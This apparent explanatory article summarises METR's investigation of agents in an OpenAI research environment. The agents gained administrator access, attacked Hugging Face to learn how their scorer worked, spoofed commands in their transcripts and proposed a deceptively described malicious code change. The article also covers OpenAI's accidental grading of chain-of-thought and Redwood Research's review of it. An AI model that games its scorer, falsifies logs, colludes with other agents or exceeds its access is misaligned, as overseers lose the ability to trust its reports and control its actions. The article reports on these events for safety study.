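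In METR's timeline, the volume of traffic raised the first alarm when earlier agents caused an outage in the repository on 4 July. OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. It worked on the vulnerability that had given agents administrator access, switched to a new repository, which erased the agents' messages, and approved a restart on 7 July. By the following evening, agents were leaving messages again. They still faced impossible tasks, and the new repository still let supposedly isolated agents see one another's activity.

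#### What the agents wanted

METR concludes that the agents' attack on Hugging Face "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", rather than by stealing answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR used for much of the analysis, read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tagged every reason it found for joining.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
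|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two totals are too close to show which explanation fits better. METR's conclusion depends more on a second judgement by the model, which labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 percent of the agents and solutions or records as the main motive for about 30 percent. METR says these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since a record of an earlier attempt might contain an answer or show how the scorer works. METR did not have time to check the labels in detail. The sample covers only one hour, so it may not represent all 700 agents.

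Other evidence supports this. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and an impossible task has no legitimate solution to steal. They had also worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. According to their messages, they still needed a way to make the flag look honestly earned.

Activity against Hugging Face also fell after the agents had found little about the scorer. This fits METR's explanation, but many of the agents had stopped running at about the same time, for reasons METR doesn't know.

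The agents were wrong about the scorer. After reading the paper on ExploitGym, they expected a model to examine their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not included this check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag. The logs may therefore be accurate about what the agents were trying to do but not about the fault in the scoring. A designer who relied on them would have thought the scorer was much stricter than it was.

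#### Checking the record

The action logs weren't fully reliable. Some agents found ways to make a transcript show a false result, or show one command while the system ran another. In one test, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". METR found such tampering in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total. The cases it found were all small, obvious tests, though it can't rule out subtler ones.

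In several of these tests, the agent's reasoning openly describes the deception, which helps to correct the action log. METR found no sign that the agents tried to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. This may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on reasoning, so the agents had not learned to hide theirs from a scorer, but METR is unsure.

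The choice of transcripts also affected what the investigators could find. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. A broader search brought the total to about 1,300. To test whether this set was complete, METR took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. It found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for nearly all the others. METR did not discover that agents had successfully falsified commands until it was working with the larger set, because its first search for deception had missed this.

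These checks show who wrote what, but not whether a stated motive caused an action. One way to test that would be to give similar agents the scorer's code and see whether they still attacked Hugging Face. METR couldn't run this test on the internal research model behind about 95 percent of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which did much of the reading, accounted for the other 5 percent. METR found that its analyses often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to private Hugging Face code under a harmless-sounding description, and the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second review, which METR requested, suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning. METR calls its answers preliminary and is less confident in them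 than in its findings about simpler incidents.

OpenAI also had some control over the published account. It set the dates the investigation covered, could redact non-public information, and limited verbatim quotations from the reasoning to thirty. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR stands by its findings but acknowledges that worries about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

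The investigation did not cover how training produced this behaviour. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took assignments from one another. The technology news site The Decoder reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour in such incidents, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Until someone does this, researchers can use the logs to infer what the agents may have been trying to achieve, but not which training reward, if any, needs repair.

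### Reasoning that a grader was not supposed to see

Developers have good reason to keep an agent's logged reasoning away from the models that grade it. A grader may lower the score when the reasoning reveals something unwanted, and training can then make the reasoning less revealing without changing the agent's behaviour. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders had been able to read recent models' reasoning during training.

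OpenAI found the mistake by building an automatic detector for this kind of training and running it on past training runs. Inferring the mistake from what the models wrote would have been difficult, because it may have removed the evidence from their reasoning. The detector should also help prevent a repeat.

OpenAI accidentally graded models' chain of thought (CoT) during reinforcement learning, then investigated whether this had done any damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's answer. It also mentions a similar mistake at Anthropic, where graders could see the reasoning in 8 percent of the training episodes for three models.

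OpenAI compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that could not, and found no clear effect on the scores. It also tracked a measure of monitorability, which stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect on the measure, but it did not rerun the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI that serious damage is unlikely. It says the evidence removes about 80 percent of the extra concern it would otherwise have about deploying these models. Its remaining concern is that both tests could miss a small but important change.

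Suppose that 0.1 percent of the affected trajectories mention a harmful goal, and that the grader lowers the score only for those. The affected grader scored 1.5 percent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories, so the penalty would apply to about 1.5 of every 100,000. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The average score would hardly change, but the model might still learn to leave the goal out of its reasoning. If the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, the monitorability measure wouldn't change either. Redwood Research puts the chance that the training suppressed something like this at roughly 3 percent.

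The comparison between graders can't rule out a small effect of the reasoning on grades, because graders disagree anyway. OpenAI found that graders with access to the reasoning agreed with graders without it about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when given slightly different prompts. If such graders normally disagree 3 percent of the time, another 1 percent caused by the reasoning would be hard to detect. Redwood Research estimates that an effect of that size could involve up to 1.5 billion tokens, assuming the whole training run used ten trillion.

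OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately rewarded or penalised certain features of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. The training did not change those features, even though all but one of the experiments used more affected samples than the training of any released model had. Redwood Research finds this convincing for the features OpenAI tested, but points out that rare admissions of a harmful goal might respond differently and suggests running the same experiments on them.

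To make the comparison between graders more informative, OpenAI could report the average difference that access to the reasoning makes to the score, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. This would show how strongly the reasoning affected the reward, whereas an agreement rate can hide small but consistent differences.

Readers outside OpenAI have to take much of this on trust. OpenAI gave Redwood Research an early draft and added answers to Redwood's most important questions, but it keeps the total amount of reinforcement learning secret for commercial reasons, so nobody outside can work out how much training even a tiny effect represents. Redwood considers the report reasonable if readers trust OpenAI on the missing details, but "absolutely not convincing" if they suspect it of selecting favourable evidence.

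In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets in OpenAI's test suite, along with code for calculating a monitorability score. Outside researchers can use these to look for kinds of omission that the tests miss, but they would still need OpenAI's training records to find out what the graders actually rewarded.
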